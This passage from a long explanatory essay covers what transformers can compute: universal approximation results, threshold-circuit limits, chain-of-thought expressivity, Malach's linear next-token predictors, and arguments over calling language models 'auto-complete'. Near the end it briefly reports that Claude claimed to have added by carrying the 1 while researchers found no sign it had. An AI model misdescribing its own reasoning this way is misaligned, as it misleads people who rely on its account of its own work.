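In the second stage, attention layers give each token a code that depends on the whole text. Each layer handles one grid value, from the lowest to the highest. It raises only the tokens with that value, by 1/δ times the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in the text. In "good night", "good" rises by 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3, to 3.2. "Night" then rises by 10 × (3.2 − 0.5) = 27, to 27.5. A final layer multiplies the largest number by 1/δ³ (here 1,000) and adds the result to every token.

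| Text | Code for the first token | Code for "night" |
|---|---|---|
| good night | 27,503.2 | 27,527.5 |
| bad night | 18,502.3 | 18,518.5 |

"Night" started as 0.5 in both texts but now has a different code in each. The feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, can therefore treat the two cases differently. This stage takes (1/δ)^d + 1 attention layers, which is again 11 in the example.

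The third stage is a long series of feed-forward layers that map each code to the required output. The original construction uses simplified versions of softmax and the activation function, so Yun and colleagues finish by showing that the ordinary versions can approximate them.

Without position vectors, reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. "Night" would have the code 27,527.5 in both "good night" and "night good", so the transformer could only approximate functions with this property. The codes also fail for texts that repeat a token, which are a negligible share of a fine grid but make up most ordinary writing. Position vectors solve both problems. For example, adding 0 to the first token and 1 to the second turns "good night" into 0.2 and 1.5, and "night good" into 0.5 and 1.2. "Night night" becomes 0.5 and 1.5.

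The third stage uses nearly all of the layers, on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn). At δ = 0.1, that is about 200 layers for two tokens of one number each. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and a context of 1,024 tokens. For vectors and a context of that size, the formula gives about 10^786,435 layers at the same δ. Yun and colleagues show that, apart from constant factors, no construction can use fewer parameters for the continuous functions that are hardest to approximate.

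They also doubt that practical transformers, whose depth is fixed, compute codes of exactly this kind. In a 12-layer BERT-style model, they replaced some of the first attention layers with convolutions, a simpler way of mixing nearby positions. Replacing one or two layers improved performance, but replacing more made it worse. They take this as a sign that attention in real models does more than the proof requires.

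### Universality with one or two layers

Two papers from 2025 show that fewer layers are enough. In *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that two attention layers with linear transformations around them are enough, without any feed-forward layers, and that one attention layer followed by a softmax is also enough.

The main step of the proof is to make attention imitate the hidden units of an ordinary network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and limits the result to a range from a to b. The attention head stores evenly spaced values from that range and gives nearly all its attention to the value closest to the weighted sum. With H heads and n tokens, the spacing error is at most (b − a)/((n − 2)H), which is 0.001 for a range from 0 to 1, 102 tokens and 10 heads. Networks of such units are universal approximators, so attention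 is too. But the construction covers the domain with a grid, and the number of heads grows in proportion to the number of grid points.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, go further and use a single head in a single layer. They divide the inputs into cells, each with a centre v_j, and give cell j the score

R(v_j·x − ½‖v_j‖²)

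where x is the whole input written as one long vector and R is a large number. The nearest centre always has the highest score, because the expression in brackets equals ½‖x‖² − ½‖x − v_j‖². Softmax then gives that cell almost all the attention. For centres at 0.25 and 0.75 and an input of 0.6, the bracketed scores are 0.11875 and 0.16875. With R = 200, the second cell gets a share of 0.99995. The value that attention returns is the target function's value at that centre, which the weights store in advance. Unlike the theorem of Yun and colleagues, this one limits the error for every input.

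The single head depends on a preceding linear layer that combines numbers from different positions and lays out one column for each cell. No standard transformer layer does this, so the result is more about the attention operation than about GPT-style models.

All four constructions store the target function's values cell by cell, and they differ mainly in where they put them:

| Result | Network | What grows with the number of cells |
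|---|---|---|
| Classical theorem, by cubes | Feed-forward layers | Hidden units |
| Yun and colleagues | Small attention and feed-forward layers | Layers |
| Hu and colleagues | Two attention layers | Attention heads |
| Liu and colleagues | One attention head after a linear layer | Stored values |

Liu and colleagues prove a version that needs fewer weights when the inputs occupy only a small part of the space. If the function changes by at most L per unit of distance, and N balls of radius ε/(3L) contain all the inputs, the number of weights grows in proportion to d × n × N. N, which measures how varied the inputs are, replaces the exponential count. Language is varied enough that N would presumably still be enormous.

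They also looked for signs of the mechanism in trained networks. They reasoned that if attention divides inputs into cells, noisy data should make sharp divisions harder to learn and so lead to smaller query and key weights. Adding noise to three sets of images did shrink the weights. This fits their account, but noise could shrink weights for other reasons, so the result is only weak evidence that trained models store functions cell by cell.

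### What the theorems don't cover

*Memetic Judo #3* needs a network that behaves intelligently on whatever people type. The theorems guarantee less than that.

First, the theorem applies to inputs of a fixed length. Yun and colleagues use a table of position vectors with one column for each of n positions, so a transformer built for 1,000 tokens has no vector for token 1,001. For a longer input, the theorem must be applied again to obtain another network. Universal approximation also does not imply Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough steps and memory, nor does Turing completeness imply universal approximation.

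The theorems also don't cover inputs outside the chosen domain. The 20-unit network for x² is accurate to within 0.1 between 0 and 1. At x = 10, where x² is 100, it still outputs 0.9025, because all its units are already on.

Defenders of the argument sometimes reply that a network could approximate extrapolation itself, taking a set of examples as input and outputting the pattern's continuation. The theorems do guarantee that such a network exists if that function is continuous and its inputs are bounded. But under the same conditions, they also guarantee a network for every bad way of continuing the pattern, and they give no reason to expect training to favour the good one.

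The theorems don't cover training. Their proofs set the weights directly, using the target function's value in every cell, whereas a developer has only examples. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, since gradient descent may not find the weights they construct. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (Ghosh, Bose and Das, 2025) points out that approximation results don't establish whether a transformer's estimates approach the right function as the data grow. Universality can even make learning harder to guarantee, because a family of models that can fit any function can also fit random answers to the training examples. A good fit on those examples alone is therefore no evidence that the model will do well on new ones.

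### A table with 10^4,699 rows

Other families of functions are universal too. Karl Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. Decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, have an equivalent property. Sutherland remarks that people seldom say "decision trees can do anything", although this is as true of trees as it is of networks.

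For language models, the point is simpler still, because tokens come from a finite list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, the number of possible contexts is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

Contexts shorter than 1,000 tokens add almost nothing to this total. A next-token predictor is therefore equivalent to a table with about 10^4,699 rows, each listing 50,000 probabilities. Any behaviour within that context length corresponds to some way of filling in the table. No theorem is needed to show this, and the table represents the behaviour exactly, whereas a network would only approximate it.

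An n-gram model, the kind phone keyboards used to run on, is a table of this sort with a much shorter context. With a 1,000-token context and enough rows, it could represent the same functions as any transformer with that context. Universality therefore doesn't distinguish a large language model from the model in an old phone keyboard.

The table can even hold answers that no general method could work out. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether the program eventually stops. But each program that fits in 1,000 tokens either stops or doesn't, so a table with the right answer in every row exists, although knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone fill it in.

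Even a hundred trillion tokens of training text cover at most 10^14 rows of the table, and the fact that a good table exists doesn't show how a model generalises to the other rows.

### Which limits do the theorems rule out?

One version of the limits claim is that no transformer could perform certain tasks, whatever its size and weights, because it only outputs next-token probabilities or only approximates a function. For tasks with bounded inputs, the theorems and the table refute this. If each prompt has a suitable response, there are next-token probabilities that produce it, and a large enough network can approximate them. Steps 4 and 5 of the argument in *Memetic Judo #3* are sound to this extent. The first commenter's analogy fails unless the "particular kind of network" is limited in size or trained in a particular way.

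In practice, the question is what a model that somebody could build and train can do. Any such model has a fixed size, which alone rules out most functions. A trillion weights of 16 bits each can be set in 2^(16 trillion) ways, or about 10^(4.8 trillion), so the architecture can compute at most that many functions. There are far more ways, 50,000^(10^4,699), to choose just the most likely token for each row of the table. Almost all of the resulting tables are random noise, so the count doesn't show that any useful task is out of reach.

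Whether a useful task is feasible depends on how large a network it needs. Sutherland mentions a more informative result. If a program can compute a yes-or-no function of a string of bits in at most T steps, some network of size on the order of T² can compute it too. Tasks with fast programs therefore don't need a cell for every possible input. The hand-coded adder with 10 parameters is a small example, and better evidence about what transformers can do than a theorem that requires 10^786,435 layers.

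*Memetic Judo #3* concludes that ever larger language models are able and likely to produce minds as capable as human ones. Universality supports only the claim that they are able to, and only if there is no limit on their size. The claim that they are likely to has to rest on the post's other evidence, such as models that learn from examples in their prompts. Davis's description of a language model as a function approximator is correct, but it can't establish a limit on what the model can do, because any system that could answer every question correctly would also be a function approximator.

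## What does generating one token after another add, and can it be learned?

A large enough network can approximate any continuous function in a single forward pass, but a real model has a fixed number of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12, so it computes next-token probabilities in 12 rounds of attention and feed-forward processing, whether the prompt asks for 2 + 2 or for a long proof. A longer prompt adds positions, but the network processes them in parallel, so the number of steps that must happen one after another stays the same.

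Generating text removes this restriction because the sampling loop runs the network again for each token, and each run can use the tokens already written.

### What one forward pass can compute

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) measures the power of a single pass by comparing transformers with threshold circuits. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. A yes-or-no problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of these gates can solve it with the same number of layers for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length.

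Parity is in TC0. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For four bits, a layer of four gates can separately check whether the number of 1s is at least 1, at most 1, at least 3 and at most 3. Three of these checks succeed if the number is odd and two if it is even, so a final gate can compute parity by testing for at least three successes. The same design for 1,000 bits needs 1,001 gates but still two layers.

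Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, in one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits in each internal number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, about 20 bits are enough to point to any position, but far too few to store the whole text in one number. The proof also requires that the feed-forward parts use limited memory and that one simple program can write out the circuits for every input length. Without that last condition, the circuits could have answers built in that no program could work out, like the table with 10^4,699 rows.

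The theorem alone doesn't rule out any specific task for transformers. Most computer scientists believe that TC0 leaves out many problems that ordinary programs solve quickly, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can solve every system of linear equations exactly in one pass. For some other problems, there is no clear expectation yet. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether TC0 circuits can, in general, work out a student's mastery of a topic from a deep tree of prerequisites.

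Even if the conjecture is true, the limits apply only to inputs above some length, which the theorem doesn't give. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their set-up doesn't cover a model that uses its own earlier output, as a chatbot does for every token after the first.

They suspect that the limit comes from the same parallelism that makes training fast. A transformer processes all positions at once, which lets developers train it on enormous amounts of text, but any equally parallel architecture would probably have similar limits.

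### Tokens as working memory

To find the parity of 1011 one bit at a time, a model can write down a running value after each bit:

| Next bit | Running value before | Running value after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last of these is the answer. Each step needs only the previous running value and one new bit, which attention can fetch and the feed-forward part can combine. The same few layers work at every step, so a string of 1,000 bits takes 1,000 tokens but no extra layers, as long as the model can tell the positions apart.

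At each new position, a transformer layer can use vectors from the layer below it at earlier positions, but the last layer's result can return to the first layer only as the chosen token. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, so a long calculation has to pass its intermediate results along in small pieces.

This weakens any claim that transformers are limited because they generate one token at a time. A single pass has limited depth, but generating one token after another lets the same weights carry out a longer calculation.

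How much longer depends on how many tokens the model may write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a later paper by the same two researchers, works out what different amounts allow for an input of length n:

| Intermediate tokens | Example for n = 1,000 | What becomes computable |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple of log n | 10 | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
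| A multiple of n | 1,000 | All regular languages, but nothing beyond context-sensitive ones |
| A power of n | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one pass, such as the strings with an odd number of 1s. Recognising a context-sensitive language takes memory at most proportional to the length of the input. P is the set of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input length, which includes most of what people regard as practical computing.

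A few tokens add little, because a model with only logarithmic memory stays fairly close to TC0. Numerical precision also matters. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a softmax transformer that uses a fixed number of bits per number and generates a logarithmic number of tokens is confined to AC0, an even weaker class. AC0 circuits can't tell whether most of the bits in a long string are 1.

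*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the general relation between tokens and computing time, again from Merrill and Sabharwal's work:

TIME(r) ⊆ CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r² + n²)

CoT(r) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with r intermediate tokens, and TIME(r) is the set that a simple computer can solve in r steps, ignoring constant factors in both cases. Each intermediate token can do the work of at least one step. An ordinary computer can reproduce the chain for an input of length n in about r² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors as well, because each new token may draw on all the earlier ones.

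### Simulating a computer

The simple computer in these results is a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a rule specifies the new state, the symbol to write and the direction the head moves.

A transformer can simulate the machine by writing one token per step to record the new state, the symbol written and the move. To write the next token, it has to work out where the head is and which symbol is there. The head's position is the sum of all the moves so far. If the moves were right, right and left, attention can average +1, +1 and −1 to get 1/3, and multiplying by the number of steps gives 1, so the head is one cell to the right of the start. That cell holds the symbol that the head last wrote there, and attention can find the step that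 wrote it.

In 2021, Pérez and colleagues gave the best-known proof that transformers can do this and are therefore Turing-complete. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) lists several idealisations that their construction relies on, including position vectors that contain i, 1/i and 1/i² for position i, an unlimited number of steps, and averaging hard attention, which divides all attention equally among the positions with the highest score. Softmax always leaves a little attention for the other positions.

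Numbers such as 1/i also need more precision as the text grows. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 to the same number.

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoided hard attention by simulating a different machine. A counter machine has a few whole-number counters, which it can raise, lower and compare with zero. For example, it can test whether a string has an even number of a's by subtracting 2 repeatedly. The transformer writes a token S for each subtraction and continues while

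(number of a's) − 2 × (number of S's) > 0

If the difference reaches 0, it writes a token that accepts the string. With four a's, it writes S twice and then accepts. With three, it writes S twice and the difference becomes −1. No rule applies, so it rejects the string. The network only needs to count tokens, which softmax attention can do by averaging. But counter machines can be exponentially slower than Turing machines, so this proof gives no reason to expect the network to be fast.

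Others have tried to use less precision. Li and Wang use a fixed number of bits and a network of fixed size, but their position vectors depend on how much memory the simulated machine will need. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, keep softmax and round numbers much as real models do. Most of the values inside their network are −1, 0 or 1, which are easy to recover after small errors. But the network needs more layers and longer vectors for longer calculations, and both grow only with the logarithm of the time limit. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts up to about 10^38 tokens.

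They also study a version in which the model regularly writes a summary of the machine's tape, state and head position, then continues from the summary alone. So the context only has to be about as long as the tape, however many steps the calculation takes.

In the table, t is the number of steps the machine takes and s is the number of tape cells it uses.

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Tokens written | Context needed |
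|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Grow with log t | About t | About t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Grow with t | Exponential in t | Exponential in t |
| Li and Wang | Hard | Fixed | Slightly more than t | About s |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Grow with log log t | About t | About t |
| The same, with summaries | Softmax | Grow with log log s | About t | About s |

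All five results assume that the context can be as long as the calculation requires. A real model's context has a maximum length, so strictly speaking no real model is Turing-complete, and neither is a laptop, because its memory is finite.

Repetition can also replace size in networks other than transformers. *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm) constructs one fixed network that takes a description of a function along with the function's input. This network can approximate any computable function if it is applied to its own output enough times, and functions that take longer to compute need more repetitions.

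### Malach's theorem

The Turing-completeness proofs use weights set by hand. Malach asks what a model can learn through training, but he answers this for a linear next-token predictor, which is much simpler than a transformer and has no attention or hidden units. It scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of numbers that represent the earlier tokens, then outputs the token with the highest score.

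Such a predictor can't compute the parity of two bits in one step. Suppose it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ reaches a threshold. The input 00 gives a sum of 0 and must produce 0, so the threshold has to be above 0. The inputs 10 and 01 must produce 1, so w₁ and w₂ each have to reach the threshold. But then their sum reaches it too, so 11 wrongly produces 1.

With intermediate tokens, the task becomes possible. For 1011, the predictor can write the number of 1s in binary, one digit at a time:

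1. Is the number of 1s at least 4? No, so write 0.
2. Is the number of 1s, minus 4 times the first digit, at least 2? Yes, so write 1.
3. Is the number of 1s, minus 4 times the first digit and 2 times the second, at least 1? Yes, so write 1.

The digits 011 are binary for 3, and the last digit is the parity. Each digit requires only a weighted sum of the input and the digits already written. Choosing the highest-scoring token turns each sum into a 0 or 1, which supplies the non-linear operation that the predictor lacks.

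Malach's theorem extends this to any program that runs efficiently. For any function that a Turing machine computes in T steps on inputs of length n, and any distribution of those inputs, there is a set of training texts from which a linear predictor can efficiently learn to approximate the function. The length of the texts is at most some power of T. The proof has three main parts:

1. Mathematicians already knew how to turn such a program into a circuit of linear threshold gates, each of which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Its size is at most some power of T.
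2. The training texts list the output of every gate, in an order that puts each gate after the ones it depends on. The predictor can then produce each output as its next token.
3. The predictor has separate weights for each position, so learning the whole chain amounts to learning many linear rules, one for each gate. Standard methods can do this efficiently.

The theorem also covers generation, where the predictor continues from its own output. To keep the chance of any error in a 1,000-token chain to 1%, it is enough to learn each token with an error rate of one in 100,000. If the predictor would get every token right when given the correct preceding tokens, it generates the correct chain.

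### The price in tokens

Malach defines length complexity as the number of tokens that a class of predictors needs to compute a class of functions. When linear predictors use the binary method to compute the parity of n bits, their length complexity grows with log n. A string of 1,000 bits takes 10 tokens, including the answer.

A transformer can use fewer intermediate tokens because it performs non-linear operations before it outputs any. For strings of four bits, attention can average the bits, which gives 3/4 for 1011. The feed-forward part can then map the possible averages 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 to 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 respectively. This simple design needs no intermediate tokens, but its feed-forward part has to be larger for longer strings.

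Malach similarly compares simpler predictors, in which each token can be the parity of any k earlier bits or tokens. Computing the parity of 100 bits takes 99 tokens if the predictor combines two at a time, but only 11 if it combines ten at a time. The predictor must also learn which bits to combine, though. There are 4,950 ways to choose two positions out of 100 and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. The training time for gradient-based methods grows with this number, so shorter chains can make learning much harder.

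### The data must contain the steps

The theorem depends heavily on its training texts, which Malach obtains from a predictor that already simulates the program and writes out every step. Training copies this procedure rather than discovering it from questions and answers.

Parity shows how much the intermediate tokens help learning. In the usual version of the problem, the learner sees only strings of n bits and their answers, and each answer is the parity of the same unknown subset of the bits. Gradient-based methods then need a number of training steps that grows like 2^n in the worst case, or about 10^30 for 100 bits. A guess that gets most of the subset right predicts the answers no better than chance, so the learner can't find the subset by gradual improvement. If the training texts also contain the intermediate tokens, even a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently.

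Malach acknowledges that texts with long chains of steps may be expensive or impossible to obtain. Ordinary writing contains some worked solutions, but a published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts, and a chess record lists the moves without the analysis. Malach concludes that simple next-token predictors could in theory learn any intelligent behaviour that a computer can simulate. This is correct given the right data, but producing that data could require a program that already has the behaviour.

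His multiplication network, which had no attention, had the same advantage. Its training text for 1394 × 8618 shows both numbers split into digits, all 16 products of digits with their powers of ten, the value of each product, and their sum, 12,013,492. Pairs such as "4×8" are single tokens, so the network can learn each digit product as one association.

The network got 96.9% of the answers exactly right on pairs of numbers it had not trained on. GPT-3.5 got 1.2%, and GPT-4 got 5.3% in an earlier study, but neither had this training. The test numbers were also the same length as the training numbers, and three quarters of all possible pairs were in the training data. Malach also trained a transformer on the same texts. It got 72% of individual digits right, compared with 99.5% for his network, but it had only 70 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the network.

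The linear model that wrote short stories had about 162 million weights and could use the last 64 tokens. GPT-4 gave its stories an average of 6.3 out of 10 for grammar and 5.2 for plot. A transformer with about 1 million parameters got 6.9 and 5.6, and one with 33 million got 8.0 and 6.9. In one of the linear model's stories, Alice lies down for a nap and starts to cry, then hears a noise that turns out to be a tree.

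These results suggest that architecture matters a great deal for efficiency. The linear model had about 160 times as many weights as the small transformer and still did slightly worse on both grades.

### What transformers learn in practice

A transformer may be able to represent a procedure but not learn it in training, or learn it only for inputs of familiar lengths. Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a Sudoku solver that fills in one cell at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Solving a hard puzzle this way takes thousands or even millions of tokens.

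Models that wrote the whole search as one chain failed on puzzles that needed much longer chains than any in training. Six-layer models had trouble even with chain lengths covered in training when these ranged up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers solved that problem, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This agrees better with the paper's own theorem that longer calculations need a larger network than with earlier theorems that they need more precise numbers.

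The models that wrote summaries did far better. A 12-layer model trained on puzzles of up to 4,096 tokens solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which each took between 1 and 9 million tokens. A harder puzzle takes more segments, but they are no longer than those in training, so the model never works with an unfamiliar length. Writing summaries wouldn't help with a task whose intermediate results keep growing.

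Sudoku is only one task, and Brösamle and Eckstein warn that their theorems still overestimate what transformers learn. For example, they prove that transformers can recognise every regular language up to a chosen length, yet researchers have found it hard to train transformers on such tasks.

In 2025, Huang and colleagues developed a theory of which procedures should carry over to longer inputs, and Jiang and colleagues extended it to intermediate tokens. The theory uses a small programming language called C-RASP, whose programs can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add up such counts and compare them. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether there have been more a's than b's so far. The theory describes an ideal learner that receives all inputs up to some length and prefers small, simple transformers that fit them. If a C-RASP program can do the task, the learner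 finds a rule that works for every length once its training inputs are long enough.

Parity is in TC0, but no C-RASP program can compute it directly, so the theory gives no such guarantee for answering in one pass. With intermediate tokens, the model can subtract 2 repeatedly, which is a C-RASP program, so the guarantee applies. Intermediate tokens can therefore make a task easier to learn at all lengths, even when a transformer could in principle compute the answer in one pass.

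Some tasks need more than counting. A C-RASP program can't recognise palindromes in general, even with intermediate tokens, unless attention also accounts for how positions relate to each other. Jiang and colleagues prove that one way of encoding these relations makes every computable task possible.

They tested the theory on five number tasks, such as recognising primes and checking multiplications. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. The numbers were either in unary, where 5 is aaaaa, or in binary, where 5 is 101. The table gives the range of accuracy across the five tasks.

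| Form of the numbers | 1–100 symbols | 101–200 symbols | 201–300 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary | 99.9–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.7–100% |
| Binary, with relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, without relative positions | 64.4–95% | 0.02–0.4% | 0% |

The theory predicted this pattern. In the last row, a model with 95% accuracy on primes at the trained lengths had 0.4% accuracy on slightly longer ones. Good results at the trained lengths are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a general rule.

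However, the theory describes an ideal learner, not gradient descent, and doesn't specify how long the training inputs need to be. It also doesn't explain why success on longer inputs could depend on the random seed in earlier tests on adding 100-digit numbers.

### Steps the model writes itself

With reinforcement learning, the training data does not need to contain the intermediate steps, because the model writes its own. This training can't extend what the architecture could compute with the right weights, but it changes which steps the model tends to write and how many.

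Whether training with a reward works depends on how accurate the steps are at the start. Suppose a model computes the parity of 20 bits by writing the running parity after each bit, and each step is correct 90% of the time. All 20 steps are correct in about 12% of attempts. These attempts always earn the reward, while attempts with errors earn it only about 44% of the time, when the errors cancel out. Training therefore favours the correct procedure, even without worked examples.

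If each step is a coin toss instead, a fully correct chain appears about once in a million attempts. The final answer is still right half the time, so nearly all of the reward goes to chains that contain at least one wrong step. The model's learning problem is then almost the same as that of a learner that receives only questions and answers.

Pre-training on worked examples can make a model's steps accurate enough to begin with, but it isn't known in general which procedures the model can then learn from its own attempts. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* covers only what transformers can compute, and leaves to later work the question of how reinforcement learning might help them use their intermediate tokens.

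## Is "auto-complete" an accurate description or a reductive one?

"Auto-complete" accurately describes the form of a language model's output, even after reinforcement learning. Critics call it reductive because it leaves out, among other things, how the model computes next-token probabilities. Defenders think these omissions do less harm than describing the model as if it were a person.

### The case for the description

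Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, wants people to keep next-token prediction in mind so that they don't attribute beliefs to a model too readily. In a 2024 article, he called prediction an "engineering fact" about what a language model does, and wrote that a bare model "does not really know anything". Some philosophers took this to mean that such systems can never have beliefs. Shanahan replies in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that his point was about how people should use words.

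Shanahan gives the example of a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can walk over, look inside and report back, and will give a different answer if the pot is empty. A chatbot that only exchanges text can do none of this. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" involves this kind of checking, so applying it to such a chatbot without qualification encourages people to expect abilities it lacks.

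Shanahan finds the word "belief" less misleading as more is added to the bare model. A chatbot adds a loop that samples tokens and another that takes turns with the user. Developers can then add image input, the ability to fetch web pages or run code, and a robot body with a camera. Shanahan also regrets having written that many tasks requiring intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as". A multiple-choice exam can cast knowledge of history as marks in boxes, but knowing history is more than marking boxes.

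The "stochastic parrot" claim of Bender, Gebru and colleagues is about meaning rather than belief. Their 2021 paper also warned that readers would mistake fluent text for a message from someone accountable for it, as the online post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out.

Bender's 2025 book with Alex Hanna calls language models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete", according to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. She classes language models as machines for generating synthetic media, and objects that grouping them with programs for chess or protein structure creates the illusion of one system that learns flexibly. The objection is fair for protein structure, but her list of separate, purpose-built systems also includes machine translation, and a single large language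 model can both translate and answer questions.

Her co-author Margaret Mitchell uses the phrase more narrowly. In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) uses it to name a bad argument, that language models are intelligent because they produce fluent text and people associate fluency with intelligence. She does not apply it to the larger AI systems that contain language models. The argument is invalid, but people can have better reasons than fluency for calling a model intelligent.

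Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, recommends saying that a model behaves "as if" it knows the law. He argues that treating thoughtful-looking text as evidence of thought is circular, because developers design models to produce text that looks thoughtful. He accepts that the distinction between apparent and actual thought matters little for code, which either runs or doesn't. It matters more when the writer's own experience is important, as in a study of police brutality, or when a lonely person needs company as well as consoling words. The circularity argument is strongest against tests of style and weaker against tests that a model cannot pass just by producing text that looks thoughtful, such as finding a correct proof.

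### What is a language model for?

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just". They first argue that if a model is just a next-token predictor because prediction underlies what it does, it could equally be just a number cruncher, because linear algebra underlies prediction. Hardly anyone describes it that way, so a reductionist needs a reason to stop at prediction.

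Grzankowski and colleagues base their answer on an object's function, which depends on what people designed and improved it to do. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the manufacturer has hardly changed the basic formula for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues still call it "just a water displacer". Pre-training adjusts a model's weights for prediction, which makes the model more than a number cruncher. Post-training adjusts the same weights for answering questions and giving advice, so they consider the model more like Play-Doh than WD-40.

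This is a good reason to call the training claim incomplete for a post-trained model. It doesn't apply to a base model, and it has little bearing on the mechanism and limits claims. The WD-40 example even counts against inferring what something can't do from what it is for, however correctly its purpose is stated. In that example, WD-40 is just a water displacer, yet it lubricates well.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that the phrase leaves out explanations of what a particular model can and can't do. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why the first can name the pitchers of no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. A defender of the phrase can easily reply that the two models learned to predict different texts. Prediction and the training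 data together explain much more than prediction alone.

Grzankowski and colleagues draw their main comparison with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams and Richard Dawkins made famous and which treats genes as the only units of natural selection. Some genetic elements spread by copying themselves within a genome, even when this disrupts how the genome works. Selection among genes then conflicts with selection among whole genomes, and a biologist who considers only genes will miss the conflict. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose success determines which replicators spread. Grzankowski and colleagues compare tokens to replicators, and sentences and paragraphs to interactors. They argue that an account of how a model assembles a text token by token leaves out the structure that makes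 the text a sensible answer.

They claim a formal link between reinforcement learning and natural selection, because reinforcement learning makes a successful response more likely in the same way that natural selection makes a successful type more common. The link fits post-training better than pre-training, which doesn't reward responses. They don't claim that reductionism must fail for language models because it failed in biology. The more general claim, that some facts about a model appear only in a higher-level description, doesn't depend on the biology.

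### One sum at four levels

Suppose someone types "36 + 59 =" into a chatbot and it outputs 95. Several descriptions of this event can be true at once, and each helps predict different things.

At the lowest level, a computer multiplies and adds numbers. For a model with 70 billion weights, this takes roughly 140 billion operations per token. Repeating them all gives the exact probability of "95", and of every other token, for any prompt. This is the most accurate description of the model, but it doesn't let us predict the result without doing the whole calculation.

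One level up, we can describe the model as giving "95" a high probability as the next token. Together with some knowledge of the training text, this description suggests that the model will make fewer mistakes on common sums than on rare ones. It also suggests that a base model is more likely to output a wrong answer if the preceding text is about a schoolboy who always gets his sums wrong. Someone who thought of the model as a calculator would not expect either effect.

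The third description is the algorithm. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path estimates the size of the total and another looks up its last digit. If the estimate is too far off, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95. If a researcher replaces the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the answer should end in 8. We couldn't make these predictions knowing only that the model outputs next-token probabilities, because a model that added by carrying the 1 would output such probabilities too.

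At the highest level of description, the chatbot answers a question. A user who assumes this can expect the same answer for 36 apples and 59 pears as for 36 + 59, without knowing about weights or tokens. But treating the chatbot as a person can lead to bad predictions. A person who adds correctly can usually explain how, whereas Claude said it had carried the 1 but researchers found no sign that it had.

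Calling a language model "just a next-token predictor" is wrong if it means that other descriptions add nothing. But the description is still useful, because it explains errors that are puzzling if we think of the model as answering questions. Piper comes close to denying this when she writes that, for almost all computer tasks, the best way to predict Claude's behaviour is to assume it will do what a very smart, very motivated person would do. One reader called this hyperbolic. A smart person who can decode a message with its letters shifted by three places can also decode one shifted by two, but GPT-4 could usually do the first and almost never the second. Newer models are much more capable, but the example shows that the comparison with a person can fail badly.

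### Evolution and the brain

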